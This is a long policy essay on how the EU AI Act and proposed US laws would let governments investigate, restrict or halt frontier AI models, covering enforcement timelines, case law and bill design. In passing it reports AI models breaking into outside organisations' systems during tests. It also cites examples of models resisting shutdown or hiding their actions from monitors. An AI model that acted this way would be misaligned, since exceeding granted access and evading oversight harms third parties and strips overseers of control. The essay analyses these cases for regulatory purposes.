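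Hamilton's complaint that executive councils let everyone blame someone else fits this procedure rather well. A French voter who dislikes glyphosate can blame Paris for abstaining or Brussels for approving it, and each can blame the other. Some governments do take responsibility. Ireland's agriculture department told the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2023) that it had voted yes because of the agencies' scientific assessments. Schmidt suffered politically for his 2017 vote because everyone knew how he had cast it. Publishing every government's vote would therefore do more to fix the problem than a new counting rule, without slowing any decisions.

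A pending proposal would give many pesticides approvals with no expiry date, so EU governments would no longer have to vote on renewing them. In November 2026, 52 learned societies and medical organisations warned that this would endanger health, and Parliament postponed its vote on the proposal until 2027, according to Boursorama's *Pesticides : le vote sur les autorisations illimitées repoussé à 2027* (2026).

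## How the EU AI Act divides power over the most capable models

Under the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, the European Commission can investigate the most capable AI models, require developers to withdraw them from the European market and fine the developers, all without the agreement of a committee of member-state governments. By contrast, the Commission must hold a vote of the member states before it approves a pesticide, although that vote is often inconclusive. The Act also created an AI Board of member-state officials, but the Commission only has to inform or consult it about individual models.

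The strictest rules apply to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Such a model can do many kinds of task, matches the abilities of the most advanced models, and could do widespread harm in the EU. The category includes frontier models and quite a few older or weaker ones.

### Who decides what

Parliament and the Council set a computing threshold in the Act itself. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order and in California's SB 53. Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as test results and the number of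 business users.

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date because better methods may let a developer train a dangerous model with fewer operations, while ordinary models keep getting bigger. The Commission can therefore change the threshold by delegated act. *Article 97* of the Act gives Parliament and the Council three months to object, and either can extend this to six. Including drafting, a new threshold would probably take nine months to a year. RTR's *Companion legislation*, an undated guide from Austria's telecoms regulator, reports that the Commission had not yet used any of its delegated powers under the Act.

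No public body has set the acceptable level of risk. Article 55 requires developers to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this and leaves each company to define and justify the level of risk it will accept. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the main absentee. California's SB 53 also lets companies choose their own thresholds, but it does not give the state the Commission's power to find that a company's choice breaks the law.

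The Commission is responsible for both finding the facts and acting on them. Its AI Office can demand documents (Article 91) and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model itself (Article 92). A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send the office a formal alert about a model (Article 90), but the Commission doesn't have to act on it. The Commission can request that a developer reduce a risk or restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93).

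A developer that refuses such a request faces a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. The 3% ceiling also applies to developers that withhold information or access, although Christoph describes a lower ceiling of 1% for them. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

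### What Council and Parliament wanted in 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service, lists the chapter among the changes the Council and Parliament made. ChatGPT came out while they were working on the law, and they disagreed about how much of the new chapter to write themselves.

The Council's position, from December 2022, left most of the rules for general-purpose AI to the Commission, which would have adopted an implementing act within 18 months setting out how the Act's requirements for high-risk uses applied to these systems. Parliament's position, from June 2023, put developers' duties in the law itself. Developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, check their training data and register their models. Parliament also wanted an independent AI Office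 with its own legal personality.

The Council and Parliament each took a position that suited its own powers. Under the Council's approach, governments would have kept influence over the details through their committee votes. Parliament has no such vote, so it had good reason to settle the details in the statute. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy went further than the Council had and called for codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties.

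The December 2023 compromise put the duties Parliament wanted into the law but left the details to a code of practice, as a concession to reluctant governments. Legislators set the threshold, but the Commission can change it by delegated act, which Parliament can block. The Commission is also responsible for enforcement. Zenner, who worked on the Act as an adviser in the European Parliament, points out that negotiators added the term "AI Office" only in the final talks, and afterwards substituted it for "AI Board" in many chapters. He thinks governments gave up many of their powers this way, probably without realising it. He counts 130 Commission responsibilities under the Act.

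### What the Commission has done with its powers

The duties on developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before getting it in June 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that its powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Fortune (2026) put the new enforcement team at 38 people, while a report that Christoph cites recommended at least 160 by 2030.

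The Act already had test cases from July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during tests. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI breach from a company blog post. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reports that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July.

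*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to developers to 24 August. On 11 September a Commission spokesman told reporters that the Commission could recall a model "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*) calls this threat new in connection with real incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent both companies requests (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission's questions to leading developers cover security, outside evaluation and how the developers monitor the use of their models.

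On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission has announced no evaluation, restriction or fine under these powers. Nearly five months after OpenAI's disclosure, the EU had made no binding decision about either incident.

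Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raised a legal problem for the Commission in October. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market, and both companies' models escaped during tests. Some lawyers think this means the Commission has no authority over the incidents. The Commission's best reply is that Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. If the exemption covered all testing, the word "development" in Article 55 would have little effect.

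According to Stanciuc's sources, the Commission's theory is that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies can answer that the Article 55 duty applies only to models on the EU market, so it can't cover one they have never sold. The Commission's reading seems fair for a version of a model already on sale, but much weaker for a purely experimental model. If the companies win this argument, the EU will have authority over a model from its launch, but little over accidents in the laboratory before then.

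### A dangerous model, step by step

Suppose a company sells a model in the EU, and outside researchers show that anyone can bypass its safeguards and use it to break into hospital networks. The company trained the model with more than 10²⁵ operations, so the Commission doesn't have to designate it as a systemic-risk model before the rules for such models apply.

The procedure comes from *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the European Commission adopted on 20 July with a favourable opinion from the member states' committee. Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) dates the draft to 12 March. According to the Commission's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026), the rules took effect on 10 August, eight days after the powers they govern.

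| Step | Who decides | Fixed time limit | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal alert (optional) | Scientific panel | None | 1–4 weeks |
| Demand for documents | Commission | Commission sets it | About 2 months |
| Evaluation | Commission, after consulting the AI Board | Commission sets it | 1–3 months |
| Request to restrict, withdraw or recall | Commission | 10 working days for the developer to respond, unless urgent | 2 weeks to 2 months |
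| Interim ban | Commission | None | Days to 2 weeks |
| Fine | Commission | At least 21 days for the developer to respond | 1–2 years |
| Court ruling | General Court, then Court of Justice | Developer has about two months to sue | 8 months to 3 years |

The likely times are estimates based on the 2026 requests and on cases under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which gives the Commission similar powers. By these estimates, the ordinary route from the alert to a withdrawal takes four to eight months. By then the company may well have replaced the model.

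To evaluate a model, the Commission can demand its weights, its source code and the same access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the developer can't see which tests the evaluators run. It may appoint outside experts, after checking whether they have had contracts with the developer in at least the previous 12 months.

The Commission's only quick option is an interim ban, which can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings open if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. A case under the platform law shows how fast this can work. On 22 April 2024 the Commission announced that it intended to suspend a TikTok scheme that paid people to watch videos, and gave the company two days to respond. TikTok suspended the scheme on 24 April, and the Commission made TikTok's promise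 binding 105 days after opening the case.

To impose a ban, the Commission needs a preliminary finding that the developer broke the Act, but a developer might follow every rule and still release a dangerous model. The Commission would then have to use the urgent version of Article 93, which lets it skip the hearing. A developer could also object that Articles 93 and 101 never mention interim measures, and that an implementing act may not add a power to a law. The Commission has a good precedent against this objection in *Camera Care* (1980), where the Court of Justice found that the power to order an end to a competition offence included the power to take interim measures, although the law didn't say so.

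A fine takes far longer because it is a punishment, which gives the developer more rights. The developer receives preliminary findings, sees the documents behind them and can reply in up to 50 pages. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes a draft that allowed at least 14 days to reply, and the final version raised this minimum to 21. The Commission took 718 days from opening proceedings against X in December 2023 to fining it €120 million, the first fine under the platform law.

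The developer could challenge a ban straight away, because the Commission would have addressed the decision to the developer. But suing wouldn't suspend the ban, so the developer would have to ask the court's president for temporary relief, which judges rarely grant for purely financial losses. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, used a fast-track procedure to get a General Court ruling in a competition case within eight months, but it lost the case in 2024. A hospital that depended on the banned model would find it much harder to sue, for the same reason that the Brussels region couldn't challenge the glyphosate renewal.

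Anthropic would have preferred this procedure to the letter it received in June. An EU ban must state its reasons, it rests on a law that legislators wrote for AI, and the developer has a clear right to sue. But the ban would do less, because it would cover only the European market, and criminals elsewhere could still use the model against European hospitals.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act before its main rules had started to apply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) came into force on 27 July 2026, 250 days after the proposal and less than two years after the original Act did.

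The main purpose of the amendments was to delay the rules for high-risk AI. Those rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices, but the technical standards that companies needed to follow them were late. RTR's guide lists ten standards that the Commission had requested by April 2025, and European standards bodies had approved only one. The amendments moved the start to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into products. The Commission had wanted to make the new dates depend on when the standards were ready, but the adopted version has fixed dates, which are easier to plan around.

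Legislators added a ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. They also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI inside the largest online platforms. National regulators would otherwise have supervised many of these.

The omnibus did not change the 10²⁵ threshold or the Commission's powers over frontier models, but it changed how the code of practice works. The Commission could previously approve the code by implementing act, making it binding on every developer, including Meta. Now it can only publish its opinion of the code. If it finds the code inadequate, it can still write common rules, but those would need a committee vote.

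Eight months is quick for a law that 27 governments and a parliament had to agree on. Congress has spent far longer on AI without passing a comparable statute. In the EU, only the Commission can propose a law, so negotiators start from one text, and there is no filibuster or presidential veto. They also had a deadline, and if they had missed it, thousands of companies would have had to follow rules before anyone had finished explaining them.

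The Act has a worse record on stability. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 needlessly spent money early, and the change became official only 25 days before the old date. But the Act's rules on frontier models survived their first revision, even though legislators had an easy opportunity to weaken them.

### Why the EU did not hand the decision to an agency

In 2023 the European Parliament wanted the AI Office to be independent, but it became part of the Commission. EU law makes it difficult to create a powerful independent agency because the Court of Justice's 1958 Meroni ruling, in a case about scrap metal, limits the delegation of discretionary powers.

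In the 1950s the High Authority, the Commission's forerunner, let two private-law bodies in Brussels run a scheme that charged steelmakers a levy to subsidise imported scrap. Meroni, an Italian steel company, refused to pay. In *Meroni v High Authority* (1958) the Court of Justice ruled that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive tasks under its own supervision, but not discretion so wide that it amounted to making economic policy, because that would shift responsibility to people the treaty had not chosen and upset the balance between the institutions.

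The *Meroni* ruling helps explain the glyphosate procedure, in which the food safety agency assesses the evidence and the Commission decides. Deciding how much danger Europeans should accept from AI in return for its benefits looks like the kind of discretion the Court had in mind.

The Court relaxed the *Meroni* rule in 2014. A law on short selling (betting that a share price will fall) allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority, an EU agency, to ban the practice in an emergency. Britain, then a member state, argued that this broke the rule. The Court disagreed, because the law closely defined the agency's power. The agency could act only against a threat to markets or financial stability that national regulators had not dealt with. It had to consult other bodies first, and a ban lapsed after three months unless the agency renewed it.

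An EU agency could therefore probably suspend an AI model for three months if the law listed the dangers that justified it, but the agency could not choose the acceptable level of risk. The EU uses a third arrangement for failing banks, in which an agency writes the rescue plan and the Commission has 24 hours to approve it or object. In June 2017 the EU used this procedure to sell Banco Popular, a large Spanish bank, to a rival overnight. The same arrangement would suit a dangerous model quite well, since experts would draft the decision and an institution with political responsibility would approve it.

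One argument for keeping the AI Office inside the Commission is that the Commission is more independent than any American regulator is now. The treaty forbids commissioners to take instructions from governments, and Parliament can remove them only all at once, by a two-thirds majority. But Zenner lists supporting the faster development and use of AI in Europe among the AI Office's tasks, so the Office both promotes and regulates the technology, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974.

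The Commission also negotiates with foreign governments. In December 2025, less than three weeks after the Commission fined X, the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the platform law, from entering the country. A separate agency could also face that kind of pressure, but it would have no trade deal to protect.

### Emergencies that the Act does not cover

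Withdrawing a model does not affect copies of its weights that people have already downloaded. The Act also excludes military uses and national security, and the Commission cannot switch off a model on a server on another continent. If an AI-driven attack shut down hospitals or power stations, the EU would need a different legal basis for its response.

The most likely legal basis is Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It lets the Council, on a proposal from the Commission, adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation", especially when certain products are in short supply. The Council decides by qualified majority, and Parliament has no vote.

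On 20 July 2022, as Russia cut gas deliveries, the Commission proposed that every EU country use 15% less gas over the winter. Ministers agreed six days later and adopted the regulation on 5 August. The saving was voluntary at first. The Commission had wanted the power to make it compulsory in a crisis, but ministers gave that power to the Council. They were willing to act quickly, but not to let the Commission decide when an emergency was serious enough to bind them.

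In March 2025 the Commission used Article 122 again, this time to propose up to €150 billion in loans for joint weapons purchases. The Council adopted the scheme, called SAFE, on 27 May. Parliament supported the loans, but its legal affairs committee concluded unanimously that Article 122 was the wrong basis, since Parliament could have passed an urgent law itself. In August 2025 Parliament asked the Court of Justice to annul the regulation. The lawsuit did not suspend the loans, and the Court usually takes well over a year to decide such cases, so governments could start borrowing before it ruled. The Court can also annul a regulation but leave its effects in place, so a victory for Parliament would mostly limit how the Council uses Article 122 in future.

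| Measure | Proposed | Adopted | Days | Did Parliament vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | 21 April 2021 | 13 June 2024 | 1,149 | Yes |
| Digital Omnibus | 19 November 2025 | 8 July 2026 | 231 | Yes |
| SAFE defence loans | 19 March 2025 | 27 May 2025 | 69 | No |
| Gas saving | 20 July 2022 | 5 August 2022 | 16 | No |

Article 122 is much better suited to responding to an AI disaster than to preventing one. Sharing out electricity after an attack on the grid is clearly about supply. An order to shut down a model that has not yet hurt anyone has little to do with the economic situation, so the Council would have to stretch the article's wording, much as an American president would have to stretch IEEPA to stop a model from serving a hospital in Ohio. The EU does at least have the interim ban for models on its own market. For anything beyond that, the Council could probably act within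 weeks, and judges would rule on whether the action was legal a year or two later.

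## Proposals for a law that lets government halt a model

Under a law that legislators wrote for AI, the European Commission can temporarily ban a dangerous model from the EU market. No American official clearly has a similar power, so in June the Commerce Department used export law against Fable 5. Some critics of that order would accept a halt if a statute authorized it and set limits on the officials who impose it.

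In August, the Center for American Progress called on Congress to consider giving the president "a clear temporary ability to restrict AI models with guardrails and protections". Any restriction would come with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and access to the courts, and "even potential congressional override". These safeguards would cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and would apply "regardless of the authority used", so officials couldn't avoid them by using export law. The Center accepts that the June order may have been legitimate but objects to the secrecy and to one person holding the power.

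This proposal outlines a law but does not set a trigger, standard of proof or maximum length for a halt. Two House bills from July include many of these provisions.

### The two House bills

The more detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) names three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows it went to two committees. The sponsors have since revised the bill, and the terms described here are from the July text.

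The other bill is the U.S. House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran. It would require large developers to build the ability to shut down their models, and would let the homeland security secretary order them to use it.

| | Center for American Progress | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders a halt | The president | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary, after consulting two other officials |
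| What they must find | Left open | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | That a serious incident has happened |
| How long it lasts | "Temporary" | Up to 45 days, then 90 | No limit |
| What happens at the end | Left open | It lapses unless the secretary renews it | Nothing ends it automatically |
| Who hears an appeal | The courts | Commerce, then a federal court | Homeland Security, or a federal appeals court |
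| Classified evidence | Left open | The developer gets everything the secretary relied on | Left open |
| Congress's role | Possible override | Notice within 3 days | A report, with no deadline |

The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, with the same thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Commerce had no such standard in June. The bill also seems to settle the argument about baselines. Its definition excludes harmful information that people can find "from a source other than a foundation model", so Anthropic could not have used that exception by showing that GPT-5.5 found the same flaws. Anthropic could still have argued that help from a rival model on general sale counts as publicly available.

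The secretary could first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to decide, possibly through an officer the secretary picks. Commerce would have to show "adequate evidence" for the order. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days. The secretary could renew it for 90 days at a time, as often as the evidence supported a new finding.

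Under the bill, no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. If the bill had been law in June, Commerce could have kept Fable 5 off the market until 27 July before a judge could review the evidence. The real order lasted 18 days, so it would have ended before a court could review it. The bill allows immediate lawsuits claiming that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional, but a company that thought officials were punishing its speech, as Anthropic did in the Pentagon case, might not fit that exception.

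In return, the law would bar all federal officials, including the president, from restricting a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. A developer could sue at once over an unauthorized restriction. This protection is strong, but officials could avoid it by citing a different reason, such as the concern about foreign military intelligence services in Lutnick's letter.

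Two smaller clauses could cause problems. The secretary needs a technical assessment only if the department has published methods for making one, so the department has less to prove if it publishes none. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials may raise that threshold but not lower it, even if smaller training runs start to produce dangerous models.

The Kill Switch Act would get a developer to court much faster. The developer would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the request would be denied if officials didn't answer within five days. It could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. But the government could act only after an incident, such as a model resisting shutdown, hiding what it is doing from its monitors, or unintentionally causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The Fable bypass would probably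 not have qualified, because nobody had shown that the model had done anything like this.

Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that Lieu and Moran introduced the bill days after OpenAI confirmed that its models had attacked Hugging Face during internal tests. But the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so a developer could argue that it would not cover such an attack. Homeland Security could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that a model has left that environment if it is inside another company's systems.

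### Licensing and the First Amendment

A licensing law would require permission before a model is released, whereas a halt stops one that already exists. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) sets out how a licensing law might survive a court challenge. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. The paper argues that no agency has the authority to license models and that, under the major questions doctrine, Congress must grant it clearly. Mark and Scher don't think the Defense Production Act is enough, because Congress wrote it to increase supplies for national defence, not to keep products off the market.

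Mark and Scher's First Amendment argument is about prior restraint, which means stopping speech before it happens. Judges presume that a direct ban on publication is unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart asked whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", and could not say that it would. In 1979 a federal judge did block a magazine article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material. They think a law classifying AI research would have to pass Stewart's test.

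Judges are more tolerant of permit systems, such as those for parades or, in the past, films. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that such a system needs: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to judicial review, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. A permit system that regulates only when or how people speak, regardless of what they say, may not need all four.

Whether any of this applies depends on what counts as speech. Mark and Scher think that a model's weights probably don't, because they are instructions to a machine, but that training algorithms probably do, because engineers write them and discuss them with one another. They also expect judges to protect a model's answers as an extension of the user's own speech. So if a licensing test looked for instructions for making a pathogen, a judge might ask whether the law serves a compelling purpose and restricts no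 more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher think the government could meet that standard by relying on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, in which the Supreme Court let Congress ban even training terrorist groups in peaceful activities. They expect judges to be more sceptical of speculative risks, such as losing control of a model.

The same four safeguards are useful for assessing the FRONTIER Act's emergency power. The Act sets a standard for using the power and puts the burden of proof on the government at the department's own hearing. In court, though, the developer would have to show that the order was arbitrary or unlawful, and it might have to wait up to 45 days before it could sue. In 1971 the Supreme Court read a customs law on obscene imports as requiring the government to go to court within 14 days and finish within 60. If judges treat a model's answers as speech, making the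 developer wait up to 45 days and then bring the case itself looks vulnerable.

Courts might treat a halt as a limit on conduct rather than speech. In 1986 the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop because of prostitution on the premises, even though the closure also stopped it from selling books. Halting a model because it breaks into hospital networks looks similar, but halting one because of what it tells users about viruses looks much more like censorship.

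Mark and Scher also want Congress to exempt AI rules from the usual procedures. A significant rule can spend 90 days in White House review, 60 in public comment and 90 in a second review, a total of 240 days, not counting drafting. Approval to collect information from companies takes even longer. The steps Mark and Scher list add up to 268 days, although they give the total as up to 208.

An emergency halt doesn't need this exemption from public comment, because an order to one company isn't a general rule and so doesn't require comment. The exemption matters for the standards on when a halt is justified. Officials can write those before any emergency, so they have less reason to skip public comment. Congress could let new standards take effect immediately and require officials to answer comments afterwards.

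### The case against approval before release

Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, opposed government vetting in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026), written in May while the White House was considering the idea. He argues that testers can measure a drug's risks because its chemical properties are fixed, whereas a language model can receive an almost unlimited range of requests and its own developers can't predict all its failures. He concludes that a government certificate would give false security, and adds that getting one would cost start-ups more, relative to their size, than Anthropic or OpenAI. He notes that Anthropic held back Mythos without a government order, and he expects lawsuits to teach the industry which designs cause harm.

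His point about start-ups is good, although a law could exempt small companies. His point about uncertainty weakens the case for approval before release but supports a power to halt. If nobody can foresee how a model will behave, some dangers will appear only after release, and somebody must then be able to stop it. Companies' self-restraint is also weaker evidence for his view than it was in May, because a month later Anthropic refused the government's request to pause Fable 5. Anthropic may have been right, but its refusal shows that a company and the government can disagree when the stakes are high.

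The Foundation for American Innovation's June essay, by Dean Ball, mainly criticizes approval without rules. Ball complained that not even the administration knew what a developer had to do to get a model approved. A published standard would resolve that complaint but not his concern about money. In a passage that Willison (2026) reprinted, Ball explained that developers have only a few months after release to earn back a frontier model's cost before rivals catch up and profit margins shrink. If that window is six months, a 30-day halt uses up a sixth of it, and the FRONTIER Act's first 135 days use up about three-quarters.

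Ball has an interest in the question because he is joining OpenAI to build a team on frontier AI policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. But he had already argued, in Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), that the law should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. That would suit routine supervision, because an inspector could examine a company's safety practices without approving each release. In an emergency, though, officials would still need to specify which model to halt.

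### A 30-day halt, with dates

If Congress had passed a law before June 2026 that required a court hearing on day 10 of any halt and ended the halt after 30 days unless a judge approved a renewal, the Fable order would have followed that timetable.

| Day | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Friday 12 June | The commerce secretary signs the order, gives written reasons, files the case in court and tells Congress |
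| 3 | Monday 15 June | The department publishes a summary and gives its evidence to Anthropic |
| 6 | Thursday 18 June | Anthropic replies with its own tests |
| 10 | Monday 22 June | The judge hears both sides |
| 14 | Friday 26 June | The judge keeps, narrows or lifts the order |
| 20 | Thursday 2 July | Last day for the government to ask for a renewal |
| 30 | Sunday 12 July | The order expires, unless the judge has approved 30 more days |
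| 60 | Tuesday 11 August | The order ends for good, unless Congress has passed a law extending it |

In a real emergency, the government could probably halt a model lawfully before holding a hearing. Mark and Scher cite a 1908 case in which the Supreme Court let Chicago seize spoiled food before any hearing.

Congress would have set in the statute how much risk Americans should accept, leaving the judge to decide on 22 June whether the bypass met that standard. The government would have had to explain what the bypass let attackers do, and Anthropic could have shown that other models found the same flaws. The judge could also have kept the public version off the market while letting the vetted partners go back to work. Commerce reached that compromise on its own on 26 June, without holding a hearing.

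Classified evidence would be the hardest part. The FRONTIER Act would give the developer "all information on which the Secretary relied" and has no procedure for classified information. Officials would probably refuse to hand over intelligence sources, and would then have to leave out their best evidence or fight over disclosure. American courts already have better methods. In criminal trials, a judge can approve an unclassified summary in place of a secret document, and lawyers for Guantánamo detainees with security clearances have read evidence that their clients could not see. In a technical dispute, some of the company's engineers would need clearances too, because a lawyer alone could not tell whether a claimed attack works. Anthropic had cleared staff, but a start-up might not, and the government controls who gets a clearance.

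### Where it would still fail

The law would give developers no remedy for a short halt. Officials could avoid the hearing by withdrawing the order on day 9, and the judge would probably dismiss the case as moot. Congress could prevent this by letting a developer claim its lost income if the order was unlawful, since a claim for money survives after the order ends. That would discourage weak orders, but it might also make officials hesitate to issue justified ones.

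Repeated renewals are the next danger. An expiry date, or sunset clause, only works if renewing the order is harder than letting it lapse. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary who issued the order also renews it, and three renewals would keep a model off the market for 405 days. By then its successors would have replaced it, so winning in court would do the developer little good. Requiring a judge's approval is better, but judges tend to defer to national security predictions, and a second approval is easier to give than the first. A firm 60-day limit avoids the problem but allows the release of a model that might still be dangerous.

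The sunset could also apply to the power itself. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has no end date. Congress put expiry dates on several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 and repeatedly extended them before letting three lapse in 2020. Those three temporary powers lasted nearly two decades, but each deadline forced a vote.

Under *Chadha*, the president could veto the congressional override in the Center for American Progress proposal. The law could instead end a halt unless Congress approves it, as H.R. 3908 would do for national emergencies. This solves the problem because a president can't use a veto to keep a halt going.

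*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, by the legal research institute LawAI, applies the same idea to the government's own AI. The name comes from the Senate's power to confirm senior officials, but the plan needs an ordinary law that both chambers pass. Congress would ban AI from certain sensitive government work, which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions and domestic military operations. The president would then have to ask for an exception for each system, and the ban would stay if Congress did nothing. Congress could attach conditions and an expiry date to an exception. A new congressional office, with separate staff for each party, would examine the systems.

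LawAI admits that Congress is gridlocked and might block useful systems. That is acceptable for a government surveillance tool, because agencies can keep using human staff. With a halt, gridlock would put the dangerous model back on the market. In the timetable above, the deadline of 11 August would fall in the summer recess, so members would have to vote before leaving or come back. Congress could guarantee a quick vote without a filibuster, but members might still vote unwisely.

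The design above makes the government file the case, so the developer doesn't have to sue. But federal judges decide only real disputes, so a timetable doesn't help if the developer won't contest the halt. If a company that depends on Pentagon contracts told the court that it agreed with the halt, the judge would probably have to end the case. Congress could let customers such as Legion LegalTech take part, since they lose the product too.

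The government could get around even that by making a request instead of issuing an order, as it did with OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6, because the 30 days start only with an order. Congress could require officials to report within three days any request to hold back a model, and adopt LawAI's proposal to penalize federal employees who deliberately break the rules. But the Justice Department, which answers to the president, would decide whether to prosecute them.
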